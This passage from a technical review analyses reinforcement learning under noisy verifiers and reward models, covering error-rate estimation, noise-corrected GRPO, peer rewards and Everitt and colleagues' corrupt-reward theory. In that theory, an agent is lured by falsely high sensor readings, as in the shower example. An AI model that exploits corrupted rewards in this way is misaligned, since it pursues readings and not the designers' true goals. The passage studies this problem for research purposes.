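| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

The reward models give continuous scores, which the researchers turned into 0s and 1s with a threshold. The models' error rates therefore depend partly on that threshold. Lowering it would make AceMath reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones.

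Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that open-source checkers often fail to recognise equivalent answers written in different formats. Gupta and Joshi report average false-negative rates for such checkers of 7% to 14% on mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions.

Some published figures look like false-negative rates but measure something else. The abstract of *TinyV* (2025) reports that over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. That is the share of rejections that are mistaken, whereas FN is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. Converting one into the other requires the acceptance rate. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, the conversion is:

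| Share of responses accepted | FN if 38.5% of rejections are mistaken |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 61% |

### Making test cases from the answer key

Training with a rule-based checker already requires an answer key. A designer can use this key to make new answers whose correctness is certain, although the key doesn't show whether the checker judged a particular response correctly.

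Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in forms that are mathematically equal by construction. Any rejection is therefore a proven false negative, and nobody has to judge it by hand. The audit covered 307,420 verdicts from four widely used verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that acceptance rates for equivalent rewrites ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and that two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

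Changing the answer instead of having the checker reread it solves the problem of identical verdicts. But the rejection rate for the rewrites is not the FN rate in training, because a model may rarely use the difficult forms. If a checker rejects 46% of unusual forms and no standard ones, and a model writes 10% of its correct answers in unusual forms, FN is 4.6%. A designer would have to measure how often the model uses each form and weight the rejection rates accordingly.

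*Noise-corrected GRPO* uses the answer key to make wrong answers as well. It sets aside 20% of the training problems, leaves half of their correct answers intact, and corrupts the other half by changing numbers in mathematics and adding bugs to code. FP is the share of corrupted answers that the reward model accepts, and FN is the share of intact answers that it rejects. The earlier bound on labelled samples applies to these counts.

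The method needs labels for only a fifth of the problems, and the reward model scores responses to the rest.

Its main weakness is that the test answers don't come from the model being trained. A changed number may be easier to spot than a plausible error in reasoning. If AceMath accepted 20% of the trained model's wrong answers instead of 2%, J would be 0.41, not 0.59. The estimated FN could be wrong too, since a reward model may score reference solutions differently from the trained model's correct ones.

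### A second look at rejected answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the false-negative rate during training by using a small language model to recheck answers that the rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that the method rechecks about 10% of rejections.

Suppose the checker accepts 500 of 1,000 responses, and the small model rechecks 50 of the rejected ones. If it finds that 6 are correct, about 60 of the 500 rejections are mistaken. If every accepted response is correct, there are about 560 correct responses in total, and the false negative rate (FN) is 60/560, or about 10.7%. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate, but it can improve as training produces more rejections to recheck.

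This approach needs no labels for the model's responses, but it treats the second model's verdicts as the truth. Suppose the second model had the same error rates as the language-model verifier on MATH-500. Of the 50 rechecked answers, it would approve about 5 of the 6 correct ones and 15 of the 44 wrong ones. The estimated FN would then be about 28%, more than twice the true rate. The designer could adjust for this by measuring the second model's error rates, but would then face the original problem of how to estimate a verifier's error rates.

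Error estimates based on a stricter second checker can be wrong in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, whose original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejects. Inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong, so treating the longer suite as the truth would make false positives look about twice as common as they are.

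*TinyV* also rechecks rejected answers with a small model, but it uses the second verdict as the reward instead of using it to estimate error rates. Its 1.5-billion-parameter verifier was trained on real and synthetic examples labelled by larger language models. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and slowed each training step by 6%. The verifier's own false-positive rate is unreported.

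That rate matters because every answer the second model wrongly approves now earns a reward. If errors are independent, combining the two MATH-500 verifiers this way would cut FN from 10.4% to 1.7% but raise FP from 0 to 33.6%, lowering J from 0.90 to 0.65. A lenient second model is less harmful if it only helps estimate FN, because its mistakes then don't directly affect the reward.

### Backward and forward corrections

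Cai and colleagues give two corrections that use the error rates. The backward correction is the surrogate reward from earlier, (observed reward − FP) / J, which needs both rates. The forward correction needs only FN and reweights each response in the policy gradient, the update that makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

The weights FN for an accepted response and FN − 1 for a rejected one have the required property. For a correct response, the average weight is

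(1 − FN) × FN + FN × (FN − 1) = 0.

For a wrong response, it is

FP × FN + (1 − FP) × (FN − 1) = −J.

With perfect verdicts, weights of 0 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones would produce the same average update as rewards of 1 and 0, because adding a constant to every response's weight doesn't change the average update. The forward correction's average update therefore has the right direction and J times the usual strength. With the rule-based checker's FN of 10.4%, it gives accepted responses a weight of 0.104 and rejected ones −0.896.

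The weights lie between −1 and 1, whereas the surrogate values grow without limit as J approaches 0. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward correction converges faster and remains stable under heavier noise.

But these weights equal the observed reward minus the constant 1 − FN. In a plain policy gradient, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, so the forward correction gives the same average update as uncorrected rewards. The backward correction gives an average update in the same direction but 1/J times as large. Under class-conditional noise, a wrong estimate of FN therefore cannot turn the average forward update in the wrong direction, though it can make the updates more variable.

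Any benefit must therefore come from lower variance, a different step size or the way the correction interacts with GRPO's normalisation. Gupta and Joshi report gains with real verifiers of 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards. The gain was much larger, from 20.4 to 31.2, in a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format. That noise was not class-conditional, so the algebra above doesn't cover it.

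### What the correction does in Dr. GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* applies the surrogate reward with one pair of error rates for all prompts. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels FP, so the correction only divides each ordinary advantage by J. Training also subtracts the penalty for drifting from the original model, which is β times a measure of drift called the KL divergence. The corrected objective is therefore

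(1/J) × average ordinary advantage − β × KL = (1/J) × [average ordinary advantage − (J × β) × KL].

The expression in brackets is the objective of uncorrected training with the penalty weight reduced from β to J × β. The factor 1/J outside the brackets multiplies every gradient, so it acts like a larger step size. For the three reward models, the correction is equivalent to these changes:

| Reward model | J | Penalty weight multiplied by | Gradient multiplied by |
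|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 4.2 |

The larger gradients may have little effect, because Adam, a standard training algorithm, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. The main remaining effect is then the weaker penalty, which a designer could produce by lowering β without estimating any error rates. However, estimating J shows how far to lower β.

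The equivalence fails if error rates differ between prompts and the correction uses a separate pair for each prompt. The correction would then strengthen the signal most on prompts where the verifier is least reliable, which a single β cannot do. *Noise-corrected GRPO* allows for such rates in its theory but leaves estimating them to future work.

With estimated error rates, the correction gave these GSM8K accuracies in Dr. GRPO:

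| Language model | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Accuracy rose in all four cases. On APPS, it rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama. These comparisons don't include uncorrected training with a weaker penalty, so they don't show whether tuning β alone would have raised accuracy as much.

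The uncorrected runs may also have been at a disadvantage because the main experiments omitted clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change the model. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the accuracy of uncorrected training by about 6 points.

### Why GRPO needs a variance adjustment

In ordinary GRPO, the correction does not change the advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. In the earlier example, four responses with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 had advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3, the surrogate rewards are 1.5, 1.5, −0.17 and −0.17. Their mean is 0.67 and their standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1.

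*Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. The variance of the surrogate rewards in a group has two parts, real differences between responses and verifier noise. The method calculates the noise part from the error rates and subtracts it:

Z = variance of surrogate rewards − m × FN × (1 − FN) / J² − (1 − m) × FP × (1 − FP) / J².

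Here m is the group's mean surrogate reward, which estimates the model's success rate on the prompt. The method then divides the advantages by √Z. With the same error rates and half the responses correct, the expected variance of the surrogate rewards is 0.67, of which 0.42 is noise. This leaves Z = 0.25, the variance of the true rewards. Dividing by √0.25 = 0.5 instead of √0.67 = 0.82 makes the advantages 1.63 times as large.

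This factor depends on the success rate, so the adjustment does more than change β. With the same error rates, the factor is 2.0 for prompts the model gets right 10% of the time and 2.7 for those it gets right 90% of the time. The adjustment thus restores the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts that Dr. GRPO was designed to avoid.

FP and FN also matter separately here, not only through J. If a verifier accepts 40% of a prompt's responses, FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3 imply a success rate of 50%. Swapping the two rates lowers the implied success rate to 17% and the standard deviation of the true rewards from 0.5 to 0.37.

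Z is correct on average but unreliable in small groups. If the verifier accepts seven out of eight responses, Z is −0.33 at these error rates, because with an FN of 0.3 the expected number of rejections is more than one in eight even if every response is correct. The method replaces negative values with a small positive number. Dividing by the square root of that number can make the advantages very large, even though the rejected response may well be correct.

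The tests with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K compare three versions of GRPO. The first row uses artificial noise with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, and the other rows use real reward models.

| Source of noise | Uncorrected | Surrogate reward only | Surrogate reward and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial flips | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
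| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The full correction scored highest each time. The paper's own algebra shows that the first two versions compute the same advantages, so the fall from 76.5% to 72.8% between them must come from chance or some detail of the implementation. The paper instead interprets it as evidence that the surrogate reward needs the variance adjustment. This 3.7-point gap is larger than any of the gains from the full correction, which are between 2.2 and 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi list this paper among several whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

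### Comparing two verifiers without labels

Recovering error rates without ground-truth labels requires repeated judgments of the same response, which several verifiers can provide. Two verifiers may be enough if their errors are independent and the prompts differ in difficulty.

Take the two MATH-500 verifiers, and suppose that a model solves 80% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones. If both verifiers keep the same error rates on all prompts, they will accept these shares of responses:

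| Prompts | Rule-based checker accepts | Language model accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 71.7% | 73.8% | 60.1% |
| Hard | 26.9% | 48.7% | 22.5% |

If the designer assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer, these figures determine the other three error rates:

1. Every answer the checker accepts is correct. On easy prompts, the language model accepts 60.1/71.7 = 83.8% of these, so its FN is 16.2%.
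2. From hard to easy prompts, acceptance rises by 44.8 points for the checker and 25.1 for the language model. Each rise is the verifier's J times the same change in success rate, so the language model's J is 0.56 times the checker's.
3. The checker's acceptance rate is its J times the success rate. On easy prompts, the language model therefore accepts FP + 0.56 × 71.7% of responses. This must equal 73.8%, so its FP is 33.6%.
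4. The language model's J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50. The checker's J is 0.50/0.56 = 0.90, so its FN is 10.4%.

The calculation uses no labels for the responses and doesn't assume the language model is always right. But it fails if the verifiers tend to reject the same correct answers, which might happen when an answer is in an unusual format. The language model would then look more accurate on the answers the checker accepts than it is overall. The estimates would also be wrong if either verifier made more errors on hard prompts.

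### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more language models helps less than you would expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It used the majority view of 100 people as the correct label for each item.

Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges tended to err on the same items. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always err together. The average was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

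9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes on two other language-inference datasets, and 2.0 votes on a task of choosing the better of two responses.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of this gap. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels.

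Unanimous mistakes are particularly damaging to label-free estimates. All nine judges chose the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and were wrong on about 29 of those. An estimator that assumes the judges err independently treats unanimous verdicts as almost certainly right, so it misses most of these errors.

These exact figures may not apply to mathematics. A third of Kohli's items came from those people disagreed on most, whereas most mathematics problems have a definite answer. But mathematics verifiers can share another source of error, because they often use the same answer key. If the key is wrong, they may all reject the same correct answer.

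Error rates estimated from agreement between judges can be too low when the judges share a source of error. Suppose half of a set of answers are correct, and 10% of both the correct and incorrect answers are misleading. Each judge independently has a 90% chance of misjudging a misleading answer and a 10% chance of misjudging any other. Each judge's true error rate is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. But the verdicts are statistically identical to those of independent judges who err 10% of the time, so an estimate based on agreement gives 10%, and J appears to be 0.8 when it is 0.64. Adding judges would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

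As with the two noisy sensors in a row, we cannot tell from the readings how much of the error comes from each stage. From the agreement between judges, we can estimate how often each judge departs from their shared leaning, but not how often that leaning is wrong.

Some methods model the dependence between judges directly. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian describes three judges, two of whom tend to agree when the true label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. If both vote 1, their agreement can be evidence that the label is 0, but a majority vote counts it as two votes for 1. The proposed model gives each pair of judges its own strength of dependence, which can differ between the two labels.

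This flexibility makes the error rates harder to recover without labels. With three judges, the model has 13 unknowns, but the verdicts provide only seven independent frequencies. It takes five judges for the number of frequencies to match the number of unknowns, at 31 each, and even then a unique solution isn't guaranteed.

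## Is it necessary to recover the matrix at all?

Recovering a verifier's error rates without labels is hard, so it matters how much an agent loses by training on the noisy reward as it is. Some researchers find that random errors only slow learning, while others find damage that more training does not repair.

### Noise as a slower clock

Rad and colleagues model GRPO as a competition between different ways of answering a prompt. They group responses into "reasoning modes", such as recurring solution paths, each of which is right or wrong. A mode with an above-average advantage gains probability at the expense of the others, much as a fitter type spreads through a population. Let p be the total probability of a wrong answer. In the simplest case, with one right mode and one wrong one, p changes at the rate

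−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The ratio J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers.

The other factors are positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 however noisy the verifier is. If J is 0, p doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, p rises and the wrong answers take over.

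To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 training steps, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, the results were:

| J | FP | FN | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
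| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed around J = 0, as predicted. But none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say the runs were too short to show whether they eventually would.

### When each kind of error costs most

The paper summarises the slowdown as a factor of 1/J, so that J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps. In the same model, this is exact for Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ. In ordinary GRPO, the slowdown also depends on the type of error and the stage of training. Solving the equation numerically for three verifiers with J = 0.6 gives these training times, as multiples of the time with a perfect verifier:

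| Share of wrong answers | FP = 0.4, FN = 0 | FP = 0.1, FN = 0.3 | FP = 0, FN = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| From 50% to 10% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| From 10% to 1% | 1.3 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and dividing by a small σ strengthens the signal. False negatives keep σ large late in training, because the verifier still rejects some correct answers. False positives keep it large at the start, when most answers are wrong.

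This could explain two findings that seem to conflict. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful, using a model that got most problems wrong throughout training. They cite their late-training result as support, but it supports the opposite ranking. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) found false negatives more harmful when training two small Qwen models on GSM8K. The equation predicts this if those models solved most of the problems during training.

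### Flipping whole groups or single responses

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, where the reward is the share of unit tests a program passes. In their main experiment, they flipped all the test results for a whole group of responses together, with a new random draw each time the prompt was used. At flip rates up to 20%, the reward late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 reached without noise. At 30% it was 2 points lower than without noise, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change in reward at a 20% flip rate is −2.9 to +1.8 points.

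Flips drawn separately for each response did more damage at the same rate than flips shared by the whole group. These are the best validation rewards at a rate of 10%, from one to six runs each:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All of one response's results | 0.864 | 0.866 |
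| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

A whole-group flip reverses the sign of every advantage. At a flip rate of 10%, the average advantage is therefore J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one. Plesner and colleagues show that the factor J also applies to unequal error rates, even in ordinary GRPO, if the whole group shares each error.

Single-response flips also create score differences between equally good responses. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct. After a whole-group flip they still have equal scores, so every advantage is 0 and the error has no effect. But if the verifier rejects just one of them, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, and training makes a correct answer less likely. When each response flips independently at a rate of 10%, 57% of such groups contain at least one wrongly rejected response.

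Tolerance to noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the mean-field model therefore predicts only slower learning.

### Penalties and limited budgets

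Rad and colleagues' prediction of an unchanged end point assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the original model. With a fixed penalty, as noted earlier, noise lowers the final success rate, though *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that it stays above the original model's. If p now stands for the success rate, the end point satisfies

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp(J / (β × σ)),

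where p₀ is the original model's success rate and β is the weight of the penalty. The proof assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy under the penalty.

The size of the loss depends heavily on β. Suppose the original model is right half the time and the verifier has FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3. At β = 1, the success rate settles at 77%, compared with almost 100% for a perfect verifier. At β = 0.1, both rates settle above 99.99%. So the theorem alone doesn't explain the losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points that Gupta and Joshi report from the paper's experiments, which also had a limited training budget.

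The two theories agree once they include the same penalty. Rad and colleagues add one to their model and find that training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J.

More computing power can't always make up for a limited number of training steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* increased the number of responses per prompt and found that the accuracy gap persisted, with sharply diminishing returns. Rad and colleagues expect extra responses to speed up learning, but the average update in their equation does not depend on group size. Larger groups only make each update less random. The experiment with extra responses shows that they are a poor substitute for a better verifier, but more training steps might still close the gap.

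### Wrong answer keys

The strongest evidence of lasting harm comes from errors that stay with a prompt throughout training. An earlier study reported that training on entirely incorrect labels came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those labels, which were a model's own supposedly wrong answers, and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the answers were right.

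When trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored below its clean-training results by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (AIME and AMC are sets of competition problems). It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang trained for three passes through the data and saw no further improvement after that, so slow learning doesn't explain the gap.

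This result is consistent with the mean-field model, because the model's J describes a single prompt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 20% of attempts, gives one particular wrong answer on 60%, and gives other wrong answers on the rest. If the answer key contains that wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts three-quarters of the wrong ones. J for this prompt is then −0.75, so training reinforces the mistake.

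Now suppose 30% of prompts have such a key and the rest have a perfect one. If the model does equally well on all of them, the overall rates are FP = 0.225 and FN = 0.3, so J is 0.475. The model learns the wrong answer on 30% of the prompts even though this J looks safe. Fresh random flips avoid this problem because J is the same for every prompt.

Zhu and Kang found signs of this reinforcement. The model earned a 149% higher average reward during training with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs also lost variety faster. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

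Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction on data where half the problems had wrong answer keys. Even with the true average error rates, it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. It and four other modified algorithms all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

Real labelling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

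### Peer rewards

If J is positive on every prompt or state, an agent can remove the constant FP without knowing its value. Wang, Guo and colleagues do this with a peer reward, which subtracts the observed reward of an unrelated, randomly chosen state-action pair:

peer reward = observed reward − ξ × observed reward of a random pair.

The weight ξ is 1 in their theory. With levels 0 and 1, let r be the true reward and r̄ the average true reward over the randomly chosen pairs. The average peer reward is then

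(FP + J × r) − (FP + J × r̄) = J × (r − r̄).

Both readings contain the same FP, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. In the running example, with FP = 0.1, FN = 0.3 and 40% of pairs high, the average observed reward is 0.34. The peer reward therefore averages 0.36 for a true 1 and −0.24 for a true 0. These averages differ by J, just as the raw averages do.

The agent must choose the random pairs by a fixed rule, so that r̄ stays constant. With more than two reward levels, the method also requires the chance of misreading a reward as a given level to be the same whatever the true level. The earlier sensor that sometimes read 1.5 as 0, but never misread 1, violates this requirement. In that example, peer rewards subtract the same amount from both actions, so the actions stay in the wrong order.

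Peer rewards also replace one constant with another. The new constant, −J × r̄, is harmless if all episodes have the same length or never end, as the proof assumes. But suppose a job takes five steps and earns a true reward of 1 on the last, while giving up takes one step and earns nothing. In the running example, the job's peer rewards total 0.36 − 4 × 0.24 = −0.6 and giving up earns −0.24, so the agent gives up.

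CartPole shows the problem in its purest form. Every true reward is the same, so at ξ = 1 the average peer reward is 0 at every step and gives the agent no reason to keep the pole up. The experiments used ξ = 0.2. These are the scores of a deep Q-network variant over ten runs, compared with about 195 for the true reward:

| Error rate | Raw reward | Surrogate, estimated matrix | Peer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
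| 0.1 | 185.2 | 183.9 | 198.5 |
| 0.2 | 168.8 | 165.1 | 195.5 |
| 0.3 | 177.1 | 192.2 | 174.1 |
| 0.4 | 185.5 | 179.2 | 191.8 |

The peer reward did best at three of the four error rates, but removing bias cannot be the reason. At ξ = 0.2, the average peer reward on CartPole is 0.8 times the average raw reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the random subtraction also breaks ties between states and so encourages exploration. In their two-state illustration, it raised the share of correct comparisons from 54.6% to 58.0% by nearly eliminating ties. Breaking the ties with a coin toss would have raised it almost as much, to 57.4%.

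The random subtraction also adds variance. For a true reward of 1 in the running example, the peer reward has a variance of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for the raw reading. Subtracting the average of many readings would cancel FP just as well and add almost no variance. Dr. GRPO similarly subtracts the mean score of the responses to the same prompt.

### Reward averaging

Averaging reduces the variance of the reward but leaves the bias, so the agent still collects FP at every step. The network that Romoff and colleagues train to predict the reward also needs as input everything the true reward depends on. For example, if a robot loses reward for using too much force, a network given only the robot's position averages away the real difference in reward between gentle and forceful actions.

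With 40% of rewards replaced by random numbers, the average improvement over the best baseline was 557% of that baseline's margin over random play. Most of this came from one robot, HalfCheetah, where the gain was 2,044%. The average gain for the other three was 62%.

Averaging works well alongside a method that removes FP. With two reward levels and equal-length episodes, subtracting the overall mean is enough. If the true rewards are also deterministic, the predictions should form two clusters, at FP and 1 − FN. The agent could then replace these values with 0 and 1, but finding the clusters amounts to estimating the matrix.

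### How much of the matrix a task requires

For class-conditional noise, the number of reward levels and the structure of the task determine how much the learner has to know:

| Task | What the learner needs |
|---|---|
| Two levels, equal-length episodes, no penalty | The sign of J |
| The same with a drift penalty, in Dr. GRPO | J |
| Two levels, episodes of varying length | FP and the sign of J |
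| Measuring the true success rate | FP and FN |
| Three or more levels | Usually the full matrix |

Most training with verifiers falls in the first two rows. A designer who can tune the penalty by checking results on clean problems may not need J either. Correcting ordinary GRPO with a penalty exactly requires both error rates, because σ depends on both.

When episodes vary in length, knowing FP is enough, because once the agent subtracts FP from every reading, FN only rescales the totals. With three or more reward levels, the agent doesn't need the matrix if the average reading rises linearly with the true reward and all episodes have the same length. Otherwise it needs a surrogate value for each level. The pendulum task has 17 of these values, but calculating them generally requires the whole matrix, which has 272 free entries.

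Every row of the table requires knowing the sign of J, which cannot be determined from noisy rewards alone. Checking a few labels is a safer way to find it than relying on a general assumption about the noise. For Llama3.1-8B-ORM, the reward model with an estimated J of 0.46, checking about 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers would typically give an estimate of J more than three standard errors above zero. Estimating J to within 10% would take many hundreds of each.

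## What if the errors depend on the state or the response?

A single confusion matrix cannot describe the errors of a robot's reward sensor that short-circuits in the shower. Suppose the sensor always reads 1 in the shower, where the true reward is 0, and is correct everywhere else. The overall false-positive rate (FP) then depends on where the robot goes. FP is 0.01 if the robot spends 1% of its unrewarded time in the shower, and 0.5 if it spends 50% of that time there.

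Knowing the current rate doesn't solve the problem. With FP = 0.5 and FN = 0, the surrogate reward is 1 for an observed 1 and −1 for an observed 0. These values average to 0 over the robot's unrewarded time, as they should, but the robot still gets as much reward in the shower as it does for a useful task. The correction gives every observed 1 the same value, so it can't distinguish a false 1 in the shower from a real one elsewhere.

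### Errors that leave no trace

Majority voting always accepts the false 1 in the shower. EM and the moment method miss it too, as they do when a verifier always repeats its verdict. The four-visit check described earlier also fails to detect it, because every pair gives a 1 either always or never, as it would with a perfect sensor.

Repeated visits can reveal the fault if the sensor also makes random errors. In the running example, FP = 0.1, FN = 0.3 and 40% of pairs are high. If a sixth of the low pairs always read 1, then with three visits to each of a huge number of pairs, the moment method returns FP = 0.12 and FN = 0.19. Both estimates look plausible, but the true average FP over the low pairs is 0.25 and the true FN is 0.3. A fourth visit to each pair would expose the problem, because all four readings would be 1 for 19.6% of pairs, whereas a single table predicts 19.2%. Detecting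 that gap takes several hundred pairs. If the faulty pairs read 1 on only 70% of visits, they look exactly like high pairs, so there is no gap.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues model such faults with a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. It replaces the confusion matrix with a corruption function, which maps the current state and the true reward to the observed reward. The function returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward, and returns the true reward unchanged in states where the sensor works. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state, and the true reward and the corruption are both deterministic.

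They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Their No Free Lunch theorem proves that when every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy can have.

The proof pairs each environment with a reversed one. In the reversed environment, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function maps 1 − r to the same observed reward that the original function gave for r. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way.

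Suppose a policy earns a total true reward of G over t steps. In the reversed environment it earns t − G. If the best policy in the original environment earns M and the worst earns m, the best policy in the reversed environment earns t − m. The regrets are therefore

- original environment: M − G
- reversed environment: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. If the best policy earns 90 over 100 steps and the worst earns 10, no agent can guarantee a regret below 40. The robot may suspect that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but the cake reading could equally be false.

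### Why one shared table escapes the theorem

Random noise alone doesn't make the true rewards recoverable, though Wang and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict the theorem because they assume a random noise model. If there were two reward levels and every state had its own confusion matrix, reversing any one state's true reward and swapping the rows of its matrix would leave the distribution of readings unchanged. With 20 states, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, explanations of the same data.

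The agent can recover the matrix because all states share it. Swapping its rows reverses every state's reward at once, so with deterministic rewards and enough visits, only two explanations remain, one with J positive and one with J negative. As before, the agent can choose between them by assuming that J is positive.

### Safe states and a cap on corruption

To make the problem easier, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made sure the sensor works in certain safe states, such as a laboratory where they have tested it, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. The researchers considered limiting the size of each error instead, but none of their examples would satisfy such a limit, because a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and almost no true reward.

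Even under these assumptions, an agent that can read each state's reward only in that state can do almost as badly as possible. This is true whether it maximises the observed reward or estimates which readings are likely to be corrupt and maximises the expected true reward. The proof uses environments that are otherwise easy, where the agent can reach every state, stay in any of them, and find many high rewards. With ten risky states, the regret can reach 0.9 per step.

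The agent eventually settles in the state it considers best, but the same readings could have come from an environment where that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest reading has the highest. This requires only two corrupt states. Safe states resemble the anchor pairs described earlier, but an anchor pair helps only because all pairs share its error rates. When errors depend on the state, a correct reading in the laboratory can't be used to estimate the sensor's errors in the shower.

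### Readings taken from other states

The agent can do better if it can learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, it could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning. They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, not on which state the information is about.

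They prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can reach every state and, for each state, it can observe that state's reward from either

- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

With q = 2, five states are enough, because at most two of the five readings are wrong and at least three agree on the true reward. This is also a majority vote, but over different states instead of repeated visits to the same one. The number of states must exceed 2q to guarantee a correct majority. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward from only one state, so it has this guarantee only if q is 0.

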